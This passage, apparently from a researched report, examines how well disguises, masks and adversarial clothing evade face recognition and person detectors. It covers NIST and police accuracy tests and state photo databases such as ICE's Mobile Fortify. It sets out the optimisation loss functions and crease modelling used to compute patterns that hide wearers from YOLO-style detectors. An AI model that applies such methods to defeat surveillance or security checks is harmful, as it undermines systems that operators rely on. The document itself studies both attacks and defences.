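| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Dusty goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
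| Straw hat, lights on | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Cap, lights on | 68% → 76% | 89% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Glasses, lights on | 59% → 73% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 88% |

The snoods lost most of their effect. Recognition of white participants wearing the blob pattern improved even more than it appears, because the study reports the percentage of names given that were correct and leaves out clips that produced no name. In 2023 the best configuration registered only six faces across all those clips, so its 33% represents at most two of the 22 people.

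The straw hat kept its effect on white participants. The drop from 55% to 45% is only two people, but there was no recovery like the one for the snoods. Petrelli and colleagues say the white light washes out the nose and the outline of a pale face. A newer model cannot recover detail the camera never recorded, but a pattern printed on thin fabric may leave much of the face's shape visible.

They also say that the hat's light made black participants easier to recognise, but their tables don't support this. In 2023 the best configuration recognised 75% of them with the lights on, compared with 88% with the lights off or with a bare face, a difference of one person out of eight. It is clear only that the light did less to hide black participants than white participants.

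In groups this small, one person changes a result by 11 or 12 percentage points. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the newer models did better on the brown and black participants because a small group is easier to tell apart. That explanation is doubtful because the software compared every face with the same 39 people.

### How much of the gain comes from picking the best result

Each figure in the table comes from the configuration that did best for that disguise and group. A real operator has to choose one configuration in advance, so the table overstates how well the software would work in practice in both years. In 2023 several configurations recognised nobody wearing a snood.

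Petrelli and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to one leading configuration from each year. It estimates how a disguise changes the odds of recognition, where

odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the probability that the software gives the right name. A coefficient b multiplies the odds by eᵇ. The 2023 coefficient for the lined snood was −3.00, and e⁻³·⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the snood cut the odds to a twentieth of those for a bare face. In 2024 the coefficient was −1.44, which cuts them to about a quarter. For the crosses, the odds rose from 22% to 64% of the bare-face odds. The goggles hardly changed, at 24% and 25%.

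So the snoods became less effective, even without picking the best result. But the cheap, ordinary goggles, which obscure the eyes, kept their relative effect on the leading configuration.

### What the stored footage allows

The researchers used the same recordings in both rounds. An operator who keeps video can also run it through newer models, so a snood filmed in 2023 has to work against every model the operator acquires for as long as the recording exists. The same is true of the cloak on a posted photo.

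The models in the two rounds were more than a year apart, although the researchers describe the second round as a comparison one year on. ArcFace, one of the strongest in the first round, dates from 2018, and ElasticFace, one of the new models in the second, came out in 2022, before the main filming. The jump from 18% to 76% therefore covers several years of progress, and a well-equipped operator could already have had some of it at the time of filming. The study doesn't suggest that anyone designed the newer models to defeat snoods. QMagFace's developers were working on difficult images in general.

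### A larger database gives some of the protection back

Searching among 39 people is easy, so Petrelli and colleagues tested the effect of a larger reference database by adding 3,000 faces from a public photo collection and repeating the search with one fixed configuration of QMagFace.

| Disguise | White, 39 enrolled | White, 3,000 added | Brown, 39 enrolled | Brown, 3,000 added | Black, 39 enrolled | Black, 3,000 added |
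|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Snood with lines | 62% | 20% | 78% | 75% | 0% | 12% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% | 30% | 78% | 75% | 38% | 38% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% | 68% | 100% | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Dusty goggles | 50% | 24% | 67% | 11% | 38% | 12% |
| Straw hat, lights on | 32% | 24% | 89% | 89% | 75% | 75% |

The extra faces barely affected the search for bare faces, but the lined and blob snoods regained much of their effect for white participants, as did the goggles for all three groups. The 39-person columns also show that fixing the configuration can reduce recognition. With the fixed configuration, QMagFace recognised none of the black participants in the lined snood, compared with 62% with the best configuration.

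The three-person example shows why the size of the database matters more to a disguised person. A search without a threshold still ranks Ana first for her disguised street picture at (0.6, −0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. If the operator then enrols Dan, whose embedding is (0.8, −0.6), the search returns Dan instead, because his similarity to the disguised picture is 0.96. A search with Ana's clean picture at (0.8, 0.6) still returns Ana, because its similarity is 0.8 to her own photo and only 0.28 to Dan's. The more strangers the database contains, the more likely one of them lies near wherever the disguise has pushed the embedding.

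For some disguises, recognition rose slightly with the larger database, probably because each clip gets the name that matches the most frames. If Ana is in a clip and five frames match Ben while four match her, the clip gets Ben's name. If two of Ben's frames instead match a newly enrolled stranger, Ben is left with three and the clip is correctly named as Ana's.

A police database can hold millions of faces, which should help the disguise further. However, Petrelli and colleagues tested only the single name assigned to each clip, not lists of candidates. They also used only open-source software, because they had promised participants that no company would receive their faces, and they say commercial systems perform better.

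In a separate test, the researchers added four video stills of each person, in different positions, to the reference database. They expected recognition to improve, but for bare faces it fell by about 20%. They suspect that the extra pictures brought different people's embeddings closer together.

### The man whose face kept coming up

When the software failed to identify a participant correctly, it often named another participant instead. In the 2023 results for white participants with bare faces, the most common wrong match was a bearded man from India, who came up 55 times, compared with 20 for the next most common. When the participants wore the disguises, he came up about 950 times.

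The rise is smaller than it looks from those two numbers. White participants made only about 220 disguised clips, so the 950 errors must be a total across many configurations or many frames of the same clips. There were ten disguise conditions for each bare-faced walk. If the count covers all ten, his errors per clip rose by a factor of about 1.7, not 17.

Petrelli and colleagues think he may have a "common face". Another possibility is that his embedding was close to many others in those particular models. The second round supports this, because the person most often misidentified in 2024 was a woman from India. A person's chance of being falsely matched thus depends partly on the software, and can change when the operator updates it. In both years, the models also confused people from different ethnic groups in the study, so an investigator could not count on every false match resembling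 the person in the video.

### Face masks before and after the pandemic

Snoods are rare, so developers have had little reason to prepare for them. Surgical masks suddenly became common in 2020, and NIST measured how quickly developers adapted.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March. The researchers drew masks digitally on photos of travellers at the US border and compared each one with the same traveller's unmasked visa or immigration photo, a task called one-to-one verification. They set the threshold so that the software wrongly accepted one in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people. The best algorithms missed about 0.3% of true matches without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered some 70% of the face. Many others that missed less than 1% without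 masks missed 20% to 50% with them.

Some developers reacted within months. One cut its error on masked faces from 43% before March 2020 to 5% in July, according to *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, a conference presentation (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported on 65 newer algorithms. Their median error on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and a few developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. Some algorithms that handled bare faces well still missed between 10% and 40% of masked ones.

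Most of the rapid progress in 2020 came from developers who had started far behind. The lowest error rate with the largest mask was about 5% in both reports. One pre-pandemic algorithm missed only 2.4% of people in a medium-sized mask, compared with 0.4% of the same people without one. This fits what Petrelli and colleagues found in their lab, where masks that left the eyes visible did not defeat even older software.

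Ngan and colleagues outline one way to adapt a system to masks. The software first checks whether a face is masked. It computes an embedding of the area around the eyes for every face, and a second embedding of the whole face if the face is bare. It compares whole faces when both are bare, and eye areas otherwise. An operator can do this with the passport photos it already has.

*FRTE Face Masks Effects*, by Neurotechnology, which sells recognition software, summarises more recent figures from NIST's continuing test, as of 20 December 2023.

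| Results as of | False pairs accepted | Best error, no mask | Best error, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 5% (largest mask) |
| November 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
| December 2023 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

The best error rate on masked faces was far lower in 2023 than in 2020, even though the 2023 test used a threshold ten times as strict. The rows are not exactly comparable because the mix of masks differs, but by the end of 2023 the best software recognised masked travellers almost as well as the best software of 2020 had recognised unmasked ones. A mask still made errors more than four times as common.

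These tests favour the operator, because the travellers were cooperating and mostly looked at the camera, and the masks were flat blocks of a single colour with nothing over the eyes. NIST's 2020 reports did not test searches through a large database, and Ngan and colleagues expected their results to give only a rough indication of how masks would affect such searches. Many algorithms made more errors with black or red masks than with light blue or white ones, and masks as wide as the face caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones.

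Progress on good photos has since slowed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a presentation by an employee of the software company ROC, compared NIST's leading algorithms from the previous three years with older ones. Accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed, while errors in matching visa photos with border photos had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. The border photos are poorer, with tilted heads and strong backlight, so the remaining gains seem to be in the kind of picture a camera takes of passers-by. NIST now also evaluates recognition in video of people who are not cooperating, according to *NIST FACE IN VIDEO EVALUATION (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025). Those conditions are closer to a disguised pedestrian's than a border desk's are.

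## Does patterned clothing hide the person wearing it?

Unlike the snoods and goggles in the previous section, a patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered. Most patterned garments target person detection, software that locates human bodies in an image without identifying them. Even if that software misses the wearer's body, a facial recognition system may still be able to read their face.

Sellers often blur the difference between facial recognition and other computer vision tasks. Adversarial Apparel's shop page *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection". Recognition software computes the embedding from an image cropped to the face, which leaves out the shirt. If Ana walks past the street camera bare-faced in a patterned shirt, her embedding doesn't change, and the software still returns her name.

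Avoiding person detection can still help the wearer. Operators use person detection to find people in hours of video, follow them from one camera to the next and set off alerts. Some systems also search for a face only where they have already detected a body, so if they miss the wearer's body, they may not search for the face. But the camera keeps recording, and an investigator who has the footage can later run a face detector over each full frame.

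### How a detector decides that a person is there

Many of these garments target YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that examine an image in a single pass. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes one version, YOLOv2. It reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction, so a 416 by 416 pixel image becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell proposes five boxes, or 845 for the whole image. For each box, the network predicts a position, a width and a height, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each kind of object it can detect.

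The score for a person is the product of two of these numbers:

person score = objectness × probability that the object is a person

The software reports a person if the score exceeds a threshold. If a box around Ana has an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 reports her. If a pattern on her shirt lowers the objectness to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the detector reports nothing. A threshold of 0.4 would still detect her, but it would also cause more false alarms from coat racks and shadows.

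Several of the 845 boxes usually overlap the same body, and one high score among them is enough for a detection. A pattern therefore has to lower all of their scores, so its designers typically minimise the highest one.

### The printed patch of 2019

Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, made a square patch about 40 centimetres wide for a person to hold in front of the body. Their program ran YOLOv2 over photos of pedestrians to find the people and pasted the patch onto the middle of each one. It varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast at random, turned it by up to 20 degrees and added noise. It then adjusted the patch's pixels to lower

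L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps penalises unprintable colours and L_tv penalises abrupt colour changes, and α and β set their weights. Sharif and colleagues used the same kinds of penalty for their glasses. The detector locates the people, so the program needs no labelled photos. Someone with footage from a particular camera could make a patch for that scene.

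The team tried lowering the detector's objectness score, its person probability, or the product of the two, and compared the results with a patch of random noise. The table shows the share of people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch pasted onto the photo | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the person probability | 77.6% |
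| Computed to lower the product | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower the objectness | 26.5% |

The 100% is guaranteed, because the same detector had marked the people in the first place. The noise patch lowered that figure by 13 points simply by covering part of the body, so part of any garment's success may come from covering the body rather than from its pattern. Lowering the product led to a patch that looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch may fail on a detector that hasn't learned to recognize teddy bears.

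All these figures come from patches pasted into digital photos. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, but give no count. The patches did not work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

### A T-shirt that creases

A patch on cardboard stays flat, while a shirt folds and stretches with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured how cloth moves and built that movement into their calculation. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it and had software find the corners of the squares in each frame. The corners show how far each part of the cloth has moved between two frames, and a formula called a thin plate spline fills in the points between them:

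Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates φ and ψ, and Δ(p) is how far it moves in one direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the whole cloth evenly, and the sum adds the creases. Each corner p̂ᵢ bends the cloth by an amount cᵢ, and U sets how that bend varies with the distance r from the corner. The values of a and c come from fitting the formula to the filmed corners, once for sideways movement and once for up-and-down movement.

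The program then looks for the pattern δ that solves

minimise (1/M) Σ E[ f(x′ᵢ) ] + λ · g(δ)

where x′ᵢ is video frame i with the creased pattern on the shirt, M is the number of frames, and E averages over random creases, lighting, blur and changes of size. For YOLOv2, f is the highest person score in the frame. The term g penalises abrupt colour changes, and λ sets its weight. To handle the printer, the team printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one.

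The researchers made the pattern from 40 short videos and tested it on others, using a detection threshold of 0.7. The success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. The table compares their shirt with a version whose design did not account for creases and with the 2019 patch printed on a shirt.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, simulated | YOLOv2, printed and worn | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, printed and worn |
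|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern, no creases in the calculation | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern, creases included | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Some press reports give higher numbers. VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt* reports 79% and 63% for YOLOv2, figures from an early draft that the team later revised.

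Simulating the creases raised the printed shirt's success rate by about 20 points on both detectors, but even the best shirt failed in more than four frames out of ten. If frames were independent, a wearer with a 57% chance of being missed in each would get through ten frames undetected about 0.4% of the time (0.57¹⁰). The real chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but an operator may need only one detection to learn that somebody walked past.

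The pattern's success rate against YOLOv2 was 47% outdoors and 64% indoors. It was 63% for someone running in place and 32% for someone sitting, whose posture hid part of the print. The pattern worked well up to about 20 degrees from straight ahead and 4 metres from the camera. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Street cameras on poles are often more than 7 metres away.

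A shirt designed against either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10% to 13% of frames, hardly better than the 2019 patch. When the program designed a shirt against both, concentrating on whichever detector it was fooling least, the simulated shirt succeeded in 53% of frames on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN. Shirts made for a single known detector succeeded in 74% and 61%, but a pedestrian doesn't know which detector the operator runs.

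### Covering the whole garment

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out that patterned clothing can become far less effective when the camera sees the wearer from another direction. They designed a texture that can cover clothes of any shape, so a camera sees part of it from every side. T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from it fooled person detectors when people wore them.

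*AdvTiles* (2026), by researchers at several Chinese institutions including the Academy of Military Science, builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles and tests it in simulated three-dimensional scenes with varied light, distance and background. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. The team then made clothes from the pattern and tested them at different distances and angles. The field has come far since the 2019 patch, but the 86.2% does not predict how often a bought shirt would work on the street against a detector its designers never tested.

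### Garments on sale

Shops have sold such clothing for several years. Cap_able, a label founded by Rachele Didero, makes patterned knitwear and tests it on YOLO, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The label's most expensive piece costs $770.

The review is one of the few hands-on tests by somebody who doesn't sell the clothes. The reviewer set up a security camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe, to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. She walked past it in ordinary clothes and then in products from several makers. All four items from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing prevented an alert. The review does not list Cap_able's garments among those that passed. The infrared-blocking glasses from Reflectacles did not prevent an alert, which makes sense because they cover almost none of the body, but they did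 defeat face unlocking on her iPhone.

She then tried the garments against a program that estimates a person's pose, and none of them defeated it. Pose estimation locates body parts such as shoulders, elbows and knees, many of which a printed shirt doesn't cover. The patterns were probably also computed to lower the score of a box around the whole body, which a pose program may not use. An operator could therefore find the wearer by running pose-estimation software on the same video.

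One reviewer tested one camera model, and the review doesn't give the number of walks or the distances. Still, it shows that some cheap garments can work against a real product whose detector their makers may never have seen.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

The German artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to a police trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* says the shirt is meant to stop the software from recognising the wearer as a person, but makes no claim about the wearer's identity. The shirt costs $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*.

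Weckert's project text, *Digital Camouflage*, describes a loop much like the one at KU Leuven. A program generates a pattern, places it on a person, measures how confidently YOLO detects that person, then adjusts the pattern and repeats until the score drops below the threshold.

Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt himself in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. A camera drew a green box marked "PERSON" around him, which vanished when he held the shirt in front of him and came back when he pulled it away. This test is closer to the cardboard patch than to a shirt worn on a walk, because he held the fabric up facing the camera. The demonstration also had no plain shirt for comparison.

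Nobody outside the police can say whether the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor. Weckert writes that such systems "cannot be publicly tested", and he used YOLO as a stand-in. Xu and colleagues' shirts transferred badly between two detectors, so fooling YOLO is weak evidence that the shirt would fool the police system.

### noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, presented his noRecognition project in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reports that he had run about 31 million tests over a year, and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. These include software used in systems associated with Flock licence plate readers, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI. His program proposes a pattern, checks whether the software still finds what the pattern covers, and uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

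Fast Company Middle East reports 31.7 million "digital tests", and a program can run that many only on simulated clothes. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of Swearingen's research on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, lists the 11 models and gives success rates for two of them.

| Kind of software | Models among the 11 | Simulated success rate in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | 5 | 61.7% on a model taken from a real camera; 90% on YOLOv5 |
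| Face detection | 4 | None given |
| Face recognition | 2 | None given |

The most useful figure comes from testing clothing against the real camera's model, which avoids the guesswork of a surrogate, though the result may not hold after the manufacturer updates the camera. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen extracted the detection file from Flock's cameras, and this is apparently the model that was tested. It missed the wearer of a full-coverage garment in 148 of 240 trials, so "defeat" here means lowering the odds of detection.

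Swearingen sensibly tests each pattern on people whose images weren't used to design it, and subtracts the result for a plain black garment of the same size. If the detector misses 65% of people in the pattern and 10% in plain black, the pattern scores 55 points. The summary doesn't give the black garment's result for the camera model, so it isn't clear how many of the 61.7 points come from the print.

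The claims about identification are much less well supported. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) describes the project as looking for designs that disrupt "person detection or facial recognition systems". The hamradio.my summary lists impersonation, in which a pattern makes recognition software match the wearer to somebody else, among the project's goals, but gives no success rate. The mention of Clearview AI could mislead a buyer, because Clearview matches faces, and a hoodie that hides a torso from a detector doesn't change the face in a bystander's photo. Swearingen himself has discussed why person detection and facial recognition are different problems, according to the notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

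In the physical test that the press reported, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. Сизов (2026), in *Білл Свірінген винайшов візерунки для свого одягу, що роблять камери спостереження сліпими*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, adds that the wheels were a challenge. A car body is large and rigid, so the print doesn't crease as it would on a walking person. The test therefore shows that a printed pattern can work against a deployed camera, but not how well a patterned hoodie would work.

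People backed a crowdfunding campaign for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters without waiting for that test. The campaign's goal was $5,000, and by 4 September 2026 it had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, or about $170 each, rawveg reports.

Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't quickly build defences against them. This protects a pattern only until he sells clothing printed with it, because camera companies can buy the clothing too.

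### Shirts printed with a face

Shirts printed with dozens of human faces were among the approaches that failed for Swearingen, according to rawveg's account of a Dark Reading article. A single printed face, however, can strongly affect recognition software. Researchers at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences in Germany studied it as a presentation attack, meaning something shown to a camera to deceive a biometric system.

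*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) considers an impostor at an automatic border gate who carries somebody else's passport, wears that person's face on a T-shirt and hides their own. The researchers had 100 shirts printed with computer-generated faces, and eight people wore them in eight situations. The paper reports how often three common face detectors found the real face and the printed one.

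| What the wearer did | Real face found | Printed face found |
|---|---|---|
| Faced the camera | 100% | 100% |
| Wore a face mask | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Looked down | 96.2% | 100% |
| Covered the face | 7.6% | 99.2% |

The detectors treated the printed face like a real one. For someone facing the camera, RetinaFace gave both faces the same average confidence, 0.98. When the printed face was of the person the systems were checking for and the wearer's own face was hidden, two recognition systems accepted the match about 99% of the time.

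The results in the table are discouraging for a user who wants to avoid recognition. If their face is uncovered, the software detects both it and the face on the shirt, so an operator who computes an embedding for each still gets the user's. The print could help if a system kept only one face per picture and happened to choose the one on the shirt. If the user covers their face, the covering hides them, and the print only gives the software a false face to detect.

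The usual defences look for signs of fakery in the cropped face, such as the patterns that a phone screen leaves in a photo. The best of five such methods had an error rate of about 12.5% on these shirts, at the setting where it missed as many fakes as it wrongly rejected real faces. Ibsen and colleagues use the whole picture instead. Their software finds the faces and the bodies, takes the lowest face and the highest body, and computes

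score = (top edge of the lowest face − top edge of the highest body), normalised

with positions counted in pixels from the top of the image. Suppose the picture is 720 pixels high and the box around the person starts at pixel 100. A real face might start at pixel 130 and a printed one at pixel 420. Dividing the gaps by the height of the picture gives 0.04 for the real face and 0.44 for the shirt. In the team's data, a threshold between about 0.3 and 0.4 separated every shirt from every genuine face. The method works whether or not the wearer hides their own face, since it uses only the lowest one.

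The perfect score comes from easy conditions, with one person in view against a white wall in a bright room. Ibsen and colleagues assume a single person, which is reasonable at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time. On a street, if a child stood in front of a tall adult, the child's low face and the adult's high body would trigger a false alarm. To prevent this, an operator would first have to pair each face with its own body.

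The check also works only if the person detector finds a body. Otherwise the program returns no score, so a pattern that defeats person detection could in principle disable the check. That would achieve little at a gate, because a face without a body is itself suspicious.

### What happens when the operator trains on the pattern

Thys and colleagues kept the detector fixed and adjusted the patch until the detector failed. An operator can instead buy the shirt, copy its print onto people in their training pictures, keep the label "person" and adjust the detector until it finds those people again. Xu and colleagues' crease formula would make the copies realistic. The print can't change after someone buys the garment, so the operator has a fixed target, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had with cloaked photos.

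Patterned clothing may be harder to defend against than patches, which cover a small part of the body. Researchers have built many defences against patches, and a common kind blanks out the suspicious area so that the detector works from the rest. If the pattern covers the whole garment, this removes most of the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examined how patch size affects such defences, then tested several of them against full clothing, in simulation and on real garments. It reported that one set of clothes broke several defences.

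Someone who buys a patterned hoodie can't count on that result. Researchers can examine the detector and compute a new pattern when the old one fails, but a customer owns one print and isn't told when the camera's software changes. The operator might not even need to retrain the detector, since Xu and colleagues' shirts rarely fooled a detector they weren't made for.

Patterned clothing has an advantage against live monitoring, because if the detector misses the wearer, no alert goes out at the time, and updating the detector later doesn't change that. Didero told the Mozilla reviewer that Cap_able's priority is to confuse systems that collect biometric data in real time. The wearer doesn't have the same advantage with recorded video, because the operator can search it again with an improved detector.

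## Which records and signals are beyond the citizen's control?

Neither wearing a patterned shirt nor cloaking a photo before posting it affects the photos a government already holds. Passport offices, licensing agencies and consulates keep photos of applicants, border officers photograph travellers, and police photograph the people they arrest. Some countries let applicants supply their own picture, but cloaking it would achieve little once a border officer took another, because one unaltered photo is enough for a match.

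### The state takes its own photographs

A state decides how its photos look, while a company that scrapes the web has to use whatever people post. According to *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, the police standard for arrest photos requires the full head, square to the camera, in even light against a plain grey background. The testers photographed 401 volunteers this way and retook any picture that didn't meet the standard.

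Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, has cloaked every photo she posted, so her pictures on the web all have the embedding (0.6, −0.8). Her passport photo still has the embedding (1, 0). An operator who searches the web with her street picture, at (0.8, 0.6), gets a similarity of zero, but the same search of the passport files returns her name, with a similarity of 0.8.

Agencies also share their records. 404 Media reports that the software company Palantir runs a database tool, Investigative Case Management, that connects separate US government databases. It also reports that the tax authority has agreed to give immigrants' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, found in Maine court records that ICE's data on a person can be used in screening by Customs and Border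 Protection (CBP).

### Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP officers identify people on US streets with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) explains that an officer points the phone at a person and the app returns biographical details and any order of removal. The app searches the government's own photos, which number 200 million according to documents that 404 Media obtained. The screen shows the photo from the person's latest encounter with CBP, but the software compares the face with every photo CBP has of them, so each border crossing can add another reference photo.

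The officer takes the query image with a phone, at close range. 404 Media describes a driver who told officers he was a citizen and would not identify himself. One of them asked him to take off his hat, because that would be "a lot quicker", and scanned his face. ICE maintains that people cannot refuse a scan and that the result outweighs even a birth certificate.

Cloaking has no effect here because the app doesn't search the web. Infrared-blocking lenses don't help against an ordinary phone camera. Face paint or printed glasses might lower the similarity score, but the officer can see them and ask the person to remove them. The app can't correctly match someone whose photo no agency holds, but that depends on the person's history, not on any tool.

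A British trial, reported in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), gives some idea of how well such close-range photos work. For every photo taken to imitate a police officer's phone picture, the software ranked the right person first among about 178,400 reference images. The trial used a different product, and the conditions were favorable because the reference photos were at most a day or two old and the photographers usually retook blurred pictures.

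*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion article by Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), states that officers used Mobile Fortify throughout Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota in early 2026. The City of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, but it is unclear how many followed a scan.

ICE also plans to give local police a second app, the ICE Task Force Module. According to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026), it would reach more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and use a database of 250 million images. Some local police already had an ICE facial recognition app by 19 June, Anderson reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the system keeps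 people's data for 15 years. If that data includes the scanned picture, each stop also gives the government a new photo.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police use live facial recognition to look for particular people in a crowd. They load a watchlist into the system before each deployment. Cameras on a van or a fixed mount capture every passing face, and the software compares each one with the watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the watchlist as people who are wanted, missing or at risk of harm, chosen from crime data and intelligence.

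Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a deployment in Manchester city centre on 12 December 2025 that scanned 40,766 faces in just under six hours, with a watchlist of 9,233. The software gave 15 alerts. Officers confirmed 13 of them as correct and made one arrest.

London's Metropolitan Police has made more than 2,100 arrests using live facial recognition, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 of those arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that those cameras scanned 470,000 people and that the police deleted the images of anyone who did not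 match. The British Transport Police had much poorer results, scanning over 330,000 faces at London stations and getting one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 police forces have used live facial recognition. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more vans, bringing the total to 50, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

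A disguise doesn't help people who aren't on the watchlist, because this system has no stored picture that would identify them. But the list also includes people police aren't seeking to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them.

Cloaking doesn't help someone on the watchlist if the reference photo comes from police files. A snood or face paint could still work, since nobody makes passers-by remove it before the camera takes the picture, but how well is unknown. The National Physical Laboratory let its volunteers wear hats and sunglasses, but its test excluded people who hide their faces.

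### How often do the British cameras recognise someone?

Mansfield's trial, also for the National Physical Laboratory, was the main official evidence for several years. In July and August 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photos and about 178,000 police custody images. The trial tested NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were then using. In 2026, the laboratory repeated the test on the same video with Corsight Apollo 4, which Essex Police uses.

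| Test | Software | Watchlist | People on the list identified | False alerts, as a share of people not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London police trials, 2016–2019 | Earlier NeoFace versions | 2,000–4,000 | 72% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mansfield, 2023 | NeoFace V4 | 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Mansfield, 2023 | NeoFace V4 | 1,000 | 89% | 1 in 60,000 |
| National Physical Laboratory, 2026 | Corsight Apollo 4 | 18,000 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |

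The laboratory calculated the false alert rates for these smaller watchlists from its results with the full set of custody images.

The figure was much lower in a street test in Chelmsford in 2025, when University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police vans. The system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the laboratory's threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex Police points out that site conditions affect both sets of results. Those conditions can't easily explain the whole gap, because the laboratory's five deployments ranged only from 84% to 93%. The camera set-up or software version may also have differed.

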